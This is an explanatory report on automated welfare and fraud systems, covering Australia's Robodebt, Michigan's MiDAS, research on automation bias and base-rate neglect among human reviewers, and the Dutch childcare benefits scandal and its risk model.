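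The legal definition gives a far larger number because, after Amato, a debt that rested on averaging alone had no valid basis, whatever the person might really have owed. In 2020 the government decided to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. According to the Royal Commission, the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, an earlier report calling for the Royal Commission, put the total at A$1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. The government that took office in 2022 refers to more than 500,000 victims in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

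Nobody knows how many of these people would have owed money if officers had checked their payslips. The department told Glenn that it had never modelled how often averaging produced debts that were too high or too low. Glenn's report includes complaints from six people whose debts fell from a total of A$20,597 to A$1,717 after reassessment. Two of them owed nothing, and the other four owed between 12% and 21% of the original demand. Because these people had complained, their debts were probably more exaggerated than most. Glenn suggested that the department test a large sample of debts, including those of people who had not replied. Auditing a random sample before the full rollout would have revealed the problem while it affected a few thousand people.

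### Compensation and accountability by 2026

The scheme was a financial failure even for the government. It cost government agencies A$971 million, according to Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. Debt collectors received A$11.6 million for pursuing nearly 300,000 debts but recovered little more than 10 cents in the dollar, according to The New Daily's *Call for debt collectors to pay up as Robodebt fallout grows* (2023).

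Recipients began a class action in November 2019, and the government settled it a year later. They received about A$112 million in 2022, on top of the refunds. In 2024 they appealed the settlement because new evidence had convinced them that it was unfair. The government agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million in compensation. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland called this the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Legal and administrative costs bring the total to up to A$548.5 million. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments should reach people between October 2026 and March 2027, but those who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

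The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in 2023. The NACC at first declined to investigate. The Inspector of the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2024) then examined that decision, focusing on what the NACC's commissioner had done after declaring a conflict of interest. An investigation began in April 2025.

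The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either of them for prosecution, because their key admissions to it cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that the NACC made no finding of corruption against Morrison, who was among the six.

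Reform has been uneven. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with published rules, a clear route to review, and a body to audit the systems. It also recommended a six-year limit on recovering debts and a pause in recovery while a person disputes a debt. The NACC reports that the government has carried out the recommendations on Cabinet proposals and on dealing honestly with the ombudsman. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions in March 2026 (*NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*).

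### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency had already automated a harsher step than Robodebt did. From October 2013 to August 2015, its MiDAS system could issue fraud findings without any official looking at the case. Like Robodebt, it followed fixed rules. When a claimant's records differed from an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they didn't reply within 10 days, or their answers didn't satisfy the rules, it issued a finding of fraud. In some cases, it had also spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, which made it falsely appear that they had worked while receiving benefits.

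Fraud requires intent, which neither a discrepancy nor an unanswered questionnaire shows. The state nevertheless penalized people as if they had intended fraud. They had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, with interest, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

In 2017 the agency agreed to stop making automated fraud findings as part of a settlement in a federal lawsuit. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that victims could seek damages from the state for violations of due process, the constitutional right to notice and a fair hearing. The state agreed to settle for $20 million later that year.

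The often repeated figure that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time comes from the agency's first review, which covered 22,427 fully automated fraud findings. A later review of 40,195 such findings put the share at 85%. "Wrong" here means the agency withdrew the finding of fraud. Some people whose findings were withdrawn may still have been overpaid by mistake, so the figures can't be compared directly with Robodebt's.

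The agency also reviewed 22,589 fraud findings in which an employee had played some part, and withdrew 44% of them. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap between their withdrawal rates doesn't measure exactly how much the employees helped. But the employees still let through thousands of false accusations.

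## How people judge cases that a machine has flagged

Michigan's figures don't show why employees accepted so many false fraud findings, or what they would have decided without the software. Experiments can help answer both questions, because researchers know which of the machine's answers are wrong and can show its answers to only some participants.

### The cockpit experiments

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to fly a simulated aircraft while watching gauges that were always right. Half of the students also had a computer that warned them of problems and recommended actions. When the computer failed to mention a problem, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the computer. When its recommendation contradicted the gauges, they followed it about 65%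 of the time.

In their 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that people miss a machine's mistakes mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. This can't be the whole explanation, because later experiments found automation bias in people who had only one task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, suggests that the difficulty of checking the machine's output also matters. A flag can be harder to check than a cockpit gauge, because a caseworker may need payslips from a former employer.

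### Checking a face after the machine has answered

Comparing faces is closer to an investigator's work. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers 12 pairs of similar faces and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. They told some volunteers that a computer had already judged each pair, told others that a human had, and gave the rest no answer to review. For each pair, half of the volunteers who saw an answer saw "same person" and half saw "different people".

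When the photographs showed different people, volunteers wrongly said "same" 19% of the time if they saw no label, 25% if the pair was labelled "same" and 17% if it was labelled "different". The labels had the same effect whether they supposedly came from a computer or a human. Volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones about as well with labels as without them, but they needed to see less resemblance to say "same" when the label said so too.

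The rise from 19% to 25% matters for face searches because every candidate they return comes with an implied "same" label. In the earlier example in which half of the culprits are in the gallery, 100 searches return about 50 correct candidates and 190 false ones. If reviewers performed like the volunteers who saw no labels, they would accept 35 correct candidates and 36 false ones. With "same" labels, they would accept 36 correct candidates and 48 false ones. In either case, review would remove most of the false candidates, but more than half of the people left would be innocent.

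Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how well people catch the errors of current commercial face recognition software when they don't know its results. Each of 801 untrained reviewers judged 12 pairs of clear, passport-style photographs. Nine pairs showed different people whom one of four algorithms would confuse at some threshold. Reviewers missed 8.5% of the errors that occur only at loose thresholds. They missed 21% of those that remain at a strict threshold, because the people whom the software still confuses there look very alike.

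A loose threshold still lets more false matches past reviewers. In a million comparisons between different people, a threshold that allows one false match in 1,000 produces 1,000, and at these rates reviewers would miss about 90. A threshold that allows one in 100,000 produces 10, and reviewers would miss about two. But a police force that tightens its threshold can't assume its staff will still catch nine in ten false matches. The reviewers also rejected a third of the true matches, and their miss rate varied almost twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy.

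Police reviewers often work in worse conditions. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that people relied more on the algorithm when masks hid part of the face. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people also rely more on automation when they are in a hurry.

Professional training doesn't remove the difficulty of matching faces. In research that Argueta and colleagues review, professional examiners were correct about 70% of the time when they compared a photograph with the eight most similar images from a gallery of over a million passports. That search used older software, and the lookalikes current software finds are probably harder to reject. In another experiment, examiners who received longer candidate lists made more false matches and found fewer true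 ones.

### Advice about people

The largest experiment with professionals comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned participants that relying on the biased AI might lead them to discriminate.

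The warning did not make participants more sceptical. Gaudeul and colleagues report that they followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. This is weak deference, since someone choosing between two applicants at random would agree with the AI about half the time. Even so, participants did not prevent the biased AI from discriminating. The fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, because participants adjusted its advice to favour their compatriots. In interviews, some asked for better guidance on when to overrule the AI.

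A University of Washington team found a similar pattern with simulated AI advice on hiring. In the study, described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and details such as their names signalled their race. The participants' choices mirrored the bias in the advice. An applicant therefore can't conclude that the software's bias had no effect just because a human made the final decision.

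Risk scores are harder to second-guess, because the reviewer doesn't know what the person will do either. In experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, members of the public who saw a risk score for a criminal defendant still predicted less accurately than the score alone. The scores also led them to raise their predictions for Black defendants and lower them for white ones.

Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* reports an experiment in which 292 students at a Swiss university predicted other people's results in a maths test from short profiles. Some could adjust the recommendations they received. They were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small ones, and their changes made the predictions less accurate on average. A reviewer who has only a short profile may be unable to recognise a large error.

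Training may help where people can check the answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to classify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. The cadets then saw an opinion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for university-educated young people in nine countries. The cadets had more training with AI, but they also took the test three years later, in 2025 rather than 2022. Both rates may be low partly because everyone had to answer before seeing the advice.

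### Why people go along with a flag

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number or answer one has already seen and adjust it too little. An official who sees "high risk" before opening a file may read an ordinary gap in someone's employment as suspicious. Similarly, when the students who predicted maths results corrected a badly wrong recommendation, they tended to change it only slightly.

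People may also stop looking for contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. In many offices, an official can likewise confirm a flag with one click but has to write a justification to dismiss it.

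Explaining why the software flagged a case doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance. According to the summary of research on people in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how language models use security software, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a caseworker can check the explanation "reported income differs from tax records", but "a combination of 15 characteristics" gives them nothing to verify, even though it sounds authoritative.

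A heavy workload makes checking even harder, although *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that experiments on time pressure have had mixed results, and that its effect may depend on the task. Confidence also matters. In one medical study the paper cites, less experienced doctors were more likely to change their diagnosis when the software gave a different one. Temporary staff, like those HMRC used for Child Benefit, may be the least willing to trust their own judgement over a match in the data.

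When people share a decision with a machine, each of them can become less careful. Parasuraman and Manzey compare this to people in a group who make less effort because they expect others to do the work. An analyst who passes on a flag may assume the investigator will check it properly, while the investigator may assume the analyst and the software have already ruled out obvious mistakes.

Officials can also have a self-interested reason to confirm flags they doubt. If a caseworker clears a fraudster, the case may appear in an audit or a newspaper, whereas the harm from pursuing an honest claimant falls mostly on the claimant. An official who expects 20 times as much trouble from clearing one fraudster as from pursuing one honest person would do best to confirm any flag with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of being right. By comparison, the agency in the Robodebt example needed a PPV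 of at least 50% to justify suspending a payment.

This pressure can also favour leniency. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research on sentencing in Maryland, where clerical errors sometimes produced the wrong recommendation. For violent offences, judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh. One possible reason is that a defence lawyer is in court to object to a harsh sentence. A benefits claimant, by contrast, is rarely present when an official reviews a flag.

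The consequence of doing nothing also matters. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. An official who must act to stop a payment may therefore hesitate. In the Child Benefit scheme, however, HMRC had already suspended the payments, so inaction left innocent families without money.

### Mistaking the software's accuracy for the chance of guilt

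The benefits software has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 25%, meaning that 25% of the claimants it flags are committing fraud. A caseworker who knows how accurate the software is can still badly overestimate this figure by forgetting that only 2% of all claimants are committing fraud. Psychologists call this mistake base rate neglect.

Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, describe two ways people can ignore the base rate. One is the confusion behind the prosecutor's fallacy, which here means reading the software's 80% sensitivity as the chance that a flagged claimant is a fraudster. The other is to treat fraud and honesty as equally likely before the flag. With a likelihood ratio of 16, that assumption gives odds of fraud of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%.

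They argue that over-reliance on AI is itself a form of base rate neglect. Such neglect probably explains some mistakes in benefits offices, where fraud is rare and caseworkers may never see the base rate. It doesn't explain the cockpit errors, in which students ignored gauges that contradicted the computer. It also doesn't explain Howard's results, because half of the face pairs matched and a 50% starting assumption would have been correct.

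One partial remedy is to use natural frequencies, which replace percentages with counts of people, as in the earlier calculation that gave 16 correct flags in every 65. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that about 24% of people solved base-rate problems when given natural frequencies, compared with about 4% when given probabilities.

An agency can tell its staff that "25 of every 100 flags are right" instead of asking them to calculate the figure. This should do more to prevent the misunderstanding, but there is little evidence on whether it changes officials' decisions. Mikhaylova and colleagues note that people who learn that evidence is unreliable often become less confident in their prediction without moving it towards the base rate, so a caseworker might feel less sure about a flag and confirm it anyway. Caseworkers who understand the figure still have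 to find out which flags are right.

### When staff overrule the machine

The best evidence that officials can correct a machine comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of possible neglect or abuse. In August 2016 the county began giving them a score of 1 to 20 for each report, from a model trained on past cases. The score estimated the risk that a child would later be removed from home or be the subject of another report. For the highest risks of removal, the screen showed that an investigation was mandatory, although a worker could dismiss the report with a supervisor's approval.

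A technical fault then fed the model wrong data in some cases, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool.

The workers used the tool. They investigated 71% of the reports that should have had a mandatory label, up from 58% of similar reports before the tool arrived. But they didn't always follow it, investigating 66% of the reports that carried the label and 57% of those that carried it only because of the fault. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others.

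De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that human review can protect people from software errors, and their results show that workers did not simply obey the software. The results are less reassuring about false flags. Workers still investigated more than half of the families wrongly labeled mandatory, compared with about 45% of all families. Some of that difference may be due to real risk, since a report that narrowly missed the mandatory threshold was still high-risk. Except at the highest scores, workers showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high.

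The errors were also unusually easy to catch. The workers could look up the correct records in another system, and they had years of practice at making these decisions without a score. A score in Allegheny counted as wrong when it differed from what the model should have calculated, so the study doesn't show how often workers caught scores that were based on the right data but were still wrong about a family.

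Judges also depart from risk scores, and this does not always make decisions fairer. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. Judges were also more likely to overrule a low or moderate score when the defendant was Black. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention after the state introduced the scores. In Allegheny, the tool had no significant effect on racial disparities.

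### Accepting the flags that fit

A system can reinforce people's mistakes even if they don't follow every flag. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen asked 124 Dutch police officers where they would go to intercept suspects after a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system predicted the escape routes and recommended one of two locations. The officers trusted and followed the advice when it agreed with their professional judgement, and explaining the advice made no difference. The researchers see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports what one already believes.

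This gives some protection against a foolish recommendation, but only if the officer already has a well-founded opinion. Police officers know from experience how suspects flee. A benefits caseworker usually knows nothing about a claimant before the flag arrives, and so has no earlier judgement that the flag could contradict. If the officer's opinion is a prejudice, confirmation bias will lead them to favour the flags that fit it.

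Selten and colleagues built on work by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who asked people in the Netherlands to assess teachers. An algorithm or a human expert predicted each teacher's performance, and other evidence contradicted the prediction. Participants didn't defer to the algorithm more than to the expert. In a further experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence.

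The researchers then repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants and did not find selective adherence, but they ran it soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. There is good reason to suspect that officials accept flags selectively, but the evidence is mixed. An agency could test for this by comparing how often its staff dismiss false flags on different groups. It would need to thoroughly recheck both the dismissed and the confirmed cases.

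### What false alarms teach the staff

Frequent false alarms can lead to the opposite of automation bias. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they are a common reason people stop using an automated aid. When 0.1% of claimants are committing fraud, the benefits software raises about 62 false flags for every correct one. A caseworker who checked 20 flags a day would find a fraudster about every three days. Dismissing every flag unread would be right more than 98% of the time, but would let every fraudster through.

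Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. The consistently accurate software gave them less reason to keep checking, so they missed its rare mistakes.

Staff may keep trusting a bad system if they don't find out about its false alarms. Robodebt raised debts against people who didn't answer its letters, and nobody discovered that many of these debts were false unless the recipient complained. A fraud system can be wrong most of the time and still keep its reputation inside the agency, because each confirmed flag looks like another success.

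### What a 95% agreement rate means

Agencies sometimes point to human review as a safeguard without saying how often reviewers disagree with the software. In the first benefits example, the software raises 65,000 flags, 16,000 correct and 49,000 false. If reviewers agree with 95% of the flags, they dismiss 3,250. Even if all the dismissed flags are false, 45,750 honest people remain under suspicion. In that case, the review clears fewer than 7% of the wrongly flagged people and raises the PPV from about 25% to 26%.

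The table shows the best possible result at several rates of agreement, on the assumption that every dismissed flag is false.

| Flags that reviewers confirm | False flags dismissed | False flags left | Best possible PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3,250 | 45,750 | 26% |
| 75% | 16,250 | 32,750 | 33% |
| 50% | 32,500 | 16,500 | 49% |
| 25% | 48,750 | 250 | 98% |

Real reviewers will do worse, because some of the people they clear will be fraudsters. If they dismissed 5% of the flags at random, they would clear 800 fraudsters along with 2,450 honest people, and the PPV would not change.

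The largest share of false flags that reviewers can remove is

(1 − agreement rate) ÷ (1 − PPV before review)

An agreement rate of 95% is therefore alarming when three-quarters of the flags are false, but it would be reasonable if 95% of the flags were correct. For London's live facial recognition alerts, which have a PPV of 99.5%, it would mean that most of the alerts officers dismissed were correct. A low agreement rate does not prove that staff are reviewing flags well, since staff who have stopped taking flags seriously will also dismiss most of them. To find out how well staff are judging flags, the agency has to investigate a random sample of both confirmed and dismissed flags.

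### From the laboratory to the office

Many experiments on automation bias use people who have little reason to care whether their answers are right. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four all tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs. Some studies of experts doing familiar work did find the bias, but it was much weaker.

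Laboratory percentages aren't reliable forecasts for a benefits office. For example, the students in Skitka's experiment followed 65% of the wrong recommendations, which probably overstates how often an experienced official would ignore plain evidence that a flag is wrong. But most experiments show participants that evidence, while officials often have to look for it. Experiments also seldom reproduce a backlog of cases, a manager's targets or the fear of clearing a fraudster. In Michigan, employees who worked on fraud findings as part of their real jobs still accepted many false ones.

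Staff are most likely to defer to the software when they have little experience of deciding without it, checking takes effort, and they rarely learn that a flag they confirmed was wrong. Debt and fraud systems often meet all three conditions. Staff are more likely to ignore alerts when they can quickly see that most are false, as with a camera that keeps flagging the wrong passers-by. Experienced staff with firm opinions may instead accept only the flags that agree with their views. This helps when they have information the software lacks, as the Allegheny workers did, but it can add their own prejudices to the software's errors.

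## Sending flagged cases to officials: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software flagged applications for childcare benefit, but an official decided every case. The officials didn't know why the software had chosen a case or how high the case had scored, so they had little to defer to. The tax authority still treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over missing papers and small mistakes. Many of them had come under suspicion through tips and group investigations rather than the software.

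Childcare benefit repays working and studying parents part of the cost of daycare, up to 96% for the poorest. About 583,000 households receive it. Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits office, pays in advance and works out the final amount after the year ends, so a mistake can grow into a large debt before anyone notices. In 2013 it emerged that a criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Fighting fraud became a political priority, and that year Toeslagen began using a machine learning model to choose which applications to check.

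### One application through the risk model

Suppose a Polish single mother earning €15,000 a year asked for more hours of childcare in 2016. Toeslagen's computers would have calculated her new benefit and prepared a draft decision. Before each monthly payment run, the risk classification model gave every draft a score between 0 and 1.

*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the model calculated the score. Toeslagen had trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher it scored. The model's several dozen indicators included the distance between the family's home and the daycare centre, and whether the applicant was Dutch. The mother's Polish nationality raised her score but could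 not have put her among the highest scores by itself. Someone with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality counted as Dutch.

The deputy finance minister responsible for benefits reported that applications scored 0.05 on average and that over 90% scored below 0.2 (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). Toeslagen sent officials as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time to review. An employee told the data protection authority that this meant the top 100 each month. But the ministry later counted about 26,000 reviews of childcare applications from 2014 to 2019, or some 360 a month (*Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, 2022).

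If the mother's request was among them, Toeslagen kept paying her old benefit but held back the increase. A new applicant received nothing until the review ended, which sometimes took several months. The official who opened the mother's file saw her citizen number but no score and no reason for the selection. They then checked whether she met the legal conditions, such as working enough hours and paying her own share of the costs. They could ask her for anything from a few documents to complete records for a long period. If she didn't send them, or Toeslagen lost them, she could lose the benefit.

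Because the score was hidden, an official couldn't misread the mother's 0.9 as a 90% chance of fraud. Toeslagen also had staff review some random applications over the years, as Britain's DWP does. Even so, an official on a supervision team could easily guess that most cases had arrived because they looked suspicious. Without knowing why a case had been flagged, the official couldn't check the reason and rule it out. For example, if the mother's daycare centre was far from her home because it was next to her workplace, an official who knew that the distance looked suspicious could have cleared it up with one phone call.

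Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) criticises the model as a black box and calls on governments to stop using such systems to detect welfare fraud. Hiding the score from officials when they first review a file is a sensible precaution against automation bias. But parents dealing with Toeslagen could not find out the reasons either, and often could not even learn which document was missing.

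### What the model learned to predict

An "incorrect" application was not necessarily fraudulent, because the rules were so strict that one missing paper could be enough for officials to reject it. Most of the first training examples were applications that officials had already reviewed, and some came from an early register of suspected fraud, so the model learned which applications officials rejected. Toeslagen later added the results of reviews that the model itself had triggered, which created the same kind of feedback loop as in predictive policing. The results of the random reviews also became training examples, which must have weakened the loop.

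Toeslagen used the model for rent benefit as well as childcare benefit, and more than two-thirds of some 90,000 reviews of the two benefits led to a lower payment. That suggests a PPV of about 67%, far higher than in most of the earlier examples. But a lower payment could result from a lost document or a late contribution as well as from a false claim, so the PPV for fraud must have been lower, though nobody knows by how much. Almost 6,000 reviews led to a higher payment because the applicant had asked for too little.

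Toeslagen also credited its risk selection with deterring fraud, because among the cases sent to officials, the share scoring above 0.8 had been falling since 2014. Its own analysts later found that the main cause was a change in the training examples.

The ministry's analysis compares the people whose applications officials reviewed with everyone who received childcare benefit:

| | Selected by the model | All recipients |
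|---|---|---|
| Not Dutch | 21% | 4% |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Applicant's average income | €14,948 | €38,485 |

These figures imply that the model selected non-Dutch parents at about six times the rate of Dutch ones. The nationality indicator can't explain all of that difference, because low income and single parenthood also raised the score, and it may explain very little. Toeslagen dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, after it had stopped improving the predictions, but in one month of 2019 non-Dutch parents still made up 21% of the 1,000 highest scores. Other indicators could stand in for nationality, such as the age of the applicant's citizen number, which Toeslagen used to tell how long someone had been in the country. The median age of the number was two years for the selected parents and 28 years for all recipients.

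Officials said they had included nationality because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in their experience, foreign applicants made more mistakes with the forms. They also pointed out that the poorest families receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. These are reasons to help such families with the application, which Toeslagen later put more effort into, but they don't justify treating nationality as a sign of risk. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that Toeslagen could have checked directly whether an applicant had the right to live in the country. It ruled that the indicator discriminated by nationality, but did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination. Amnesty disagrees and calls the practice racial profiling because it regards nationality as part of ethnicity.

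### How a small fault became a ruinous debt

Until October 2019, Toeslagen applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis. A parent who had not paid a small part of their own contribution, or whose contract lacked a signature, could lose the entire benefit. Most flags would have done limited harm if officials had just corrected the mistakes they found.

Suppose the mother's childcare cost €20,000 a year. Toeslagen paid €18,000, and she owed the other €2,000 but paid only €1,500. A proportionate rule would give her 90% of the €19,500 that the daycare centre received, so she would have to repay €450. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to repay the full €18,000.

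The standard payment plan spread a debt over 24 months, which would be €750 a month for a woman who earned €1,250. She could ask for a personal plan based on what she could afford, but Toeslagen refused these to people it had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence. According to Amnesty International, staff applied the label by default to parents they considered fraudsters if the debt was more than €3,000, without checking what the parents had intended. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) acknowledged in a second letter that staff had often applied the label too quickly when the debt exceeded a certain amount.

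The size of a debt is weak evidence of intent, and the all-or-nothing rule made it weaker still. Any parent who lost a year's benefit of more than €3,000 exceeded the threshold, whether they had forged a contract or missed a signature. The poorest parents exceeded it most easily because they received the largest benefits. The tax authority could also refuse to take part in a debt settlement because of the label. Some families fell below the subsistence level, and some lost their homes.

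A family could also end up in the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), the tax authority's register of suspected fraud, which held the names of about 270,000 people. At Toeslagen, an employee chose by hand which tips to enter. Staff also added about half of the people in Toeslagen's entries to a watch list, and the ministry could not establish why they chose those people. For a long time afterwards, officials checked every application these people made, which gave them more chances to find small faults. The results of these checks then became training examples for the risk model.

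### The 80/20 assumption

Toeslagen also investigated whole groups of parents. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team called CAF to find organised fraud by "facilitators", such as childminding agencies that helped parents make false claims. The team started from a tip about an agency and collected data on its customers. Toeslagen could then stop benefits for all of them and demand proof that they were entitled to the money.

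The 2020 parliamentary inquiry described the "80/20" assumption behind this approach, that about 80% of the parents in a suspected group were guilty and 20% were innocent. This was a base rate that nobody had measured. Even if the assumption was right, stopping the benefits of 300 families would hurt 60 innocent ones. If only 10% were guilty, it would hurt 270.

The assumption also made it hard for parents to clear their names. Suppose 90% of honest parents could produce a complete set of contracts and bank statements, but only 30% of fraudsters could. If a mother produces them, the odds that she is guilty fall to a third of what they were. An official who initially put the chance of her guilt at 80% would now put it at 57%, while one who started at 10% would put it at about 4%.

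Toeslagen could have tested the assumption with little work by checking 30 of the 300 families, chosen at random, while their payments continued. If 80% were guilty, it should have found about 24 cases of fraud. The investigators would have had to count only actual fraud. If they had also counted every missing signature, the assumption might have seemed right only because the rules were strict.

The best-known group was the customers of a childminding agency in Eindhoven, whose benefits Toeslagen stopped in 2014. In 2017 the National Ombudsman concluded that Toeslagen had been disproportionately harsh to 232 families.

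The data protection authority describes an even broader search. Tax officials had found false claims for charitable donations in the tax returns of 120 to 150 people, sent from a single internet address linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. They suspected that someone was exploiting these people. In January 2014, Toeslagen retrieved data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for benefits, including 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. Even if all 150 people had applied for childcare benefit and made false claims for it too, they would have been only 2.5% of those applicants. Toeslagen found no clear link between nationality and abuse, and said it took the matter no further.

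### How much harm came from the algorithm

Many summaries of the scandal blame the algorithm for everything. Amnesty makes a narrower claim, that the model was a small but important part of the story. Families came under scrutiny in at least four ways:

| Route | How Toeslagen chose the family | Part played by the risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk selection | Machine learning score | Chose the applications |
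| High-benefit check | Fixed rule: benefit above a set amount | None, though the check reused data prepared for the model |
| Group investigation | Tip about a childcare provider | Staff sometimes added scores to the file |
| Watch list | Staff decision, often after a tip | None in the choice, but the results trained the model |

The all-or-nothing rule and the refusal of payment plans could ruin a family that came under investigation in any of these ways. Toeslagen would have stopped the benefits of the parents in Eindhoven even without the model, and under milder rules a flag from the model would usually have led to a delay, some paperwork and perhaps a small repayment. The rules therefore probably did more of the damage than the model. But the model affected which families suffered under them, and it directed officials towards single parents, poor families and foreigners.

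No one can determine how many of the victims the model selected, because the records for 2013 are incomplete and the indicator scores for 2014 are missing. A small share of the people the model flagged were also in the FSV or labelled with intent or gross negligence, but the files don't show whether the flag led to either. The indicators also affected one another, so the ministry could not calculate how much nationality alone had added to anyone's score.

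The model's role in the group investigations is unclear too. In December 2021 the deputy minister told parliament that the model had not been used in them. Four months later, a successor corrected this (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). Staff who screened fraud tips had added the model's risk scores to their assessments, which they could pass on to the investigators. A high score may have made a tip look more credible, although the score was partly based on the family's income and nationality. Nobody has established how often the scores changed a decision.

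### The warnings and the defence

The deputy ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator in 2013, the year the model started. After hearing Toeslagen's explanation, the ombudsman's office accepted that the rules were not discriminatory in design but warned that they could be in practice. Toeslagen kept using the indicator for five more years.

Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at Toeslagen, examined the Eindhoven case. In a March 2017 memo, she wrote that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors ignored the advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020. In 2024, Palmen became the deputy minister in charge of compensating the victims.

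Childcare providers also raised concerns. Nextens, a Dutch tax information service, reports that the Eindhoven agency discovered in 2016 that the tax authority was keeping parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere complained after half of its parents lost their benefits. Almost all of those parents were of foreign descent. When the data protection authority asked about this in July 2017, the tax authority replied that it had no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not select people for checks by nationality. In April 2019 the director of Toeslagen admitted that this reply was incorrect or incomplete.

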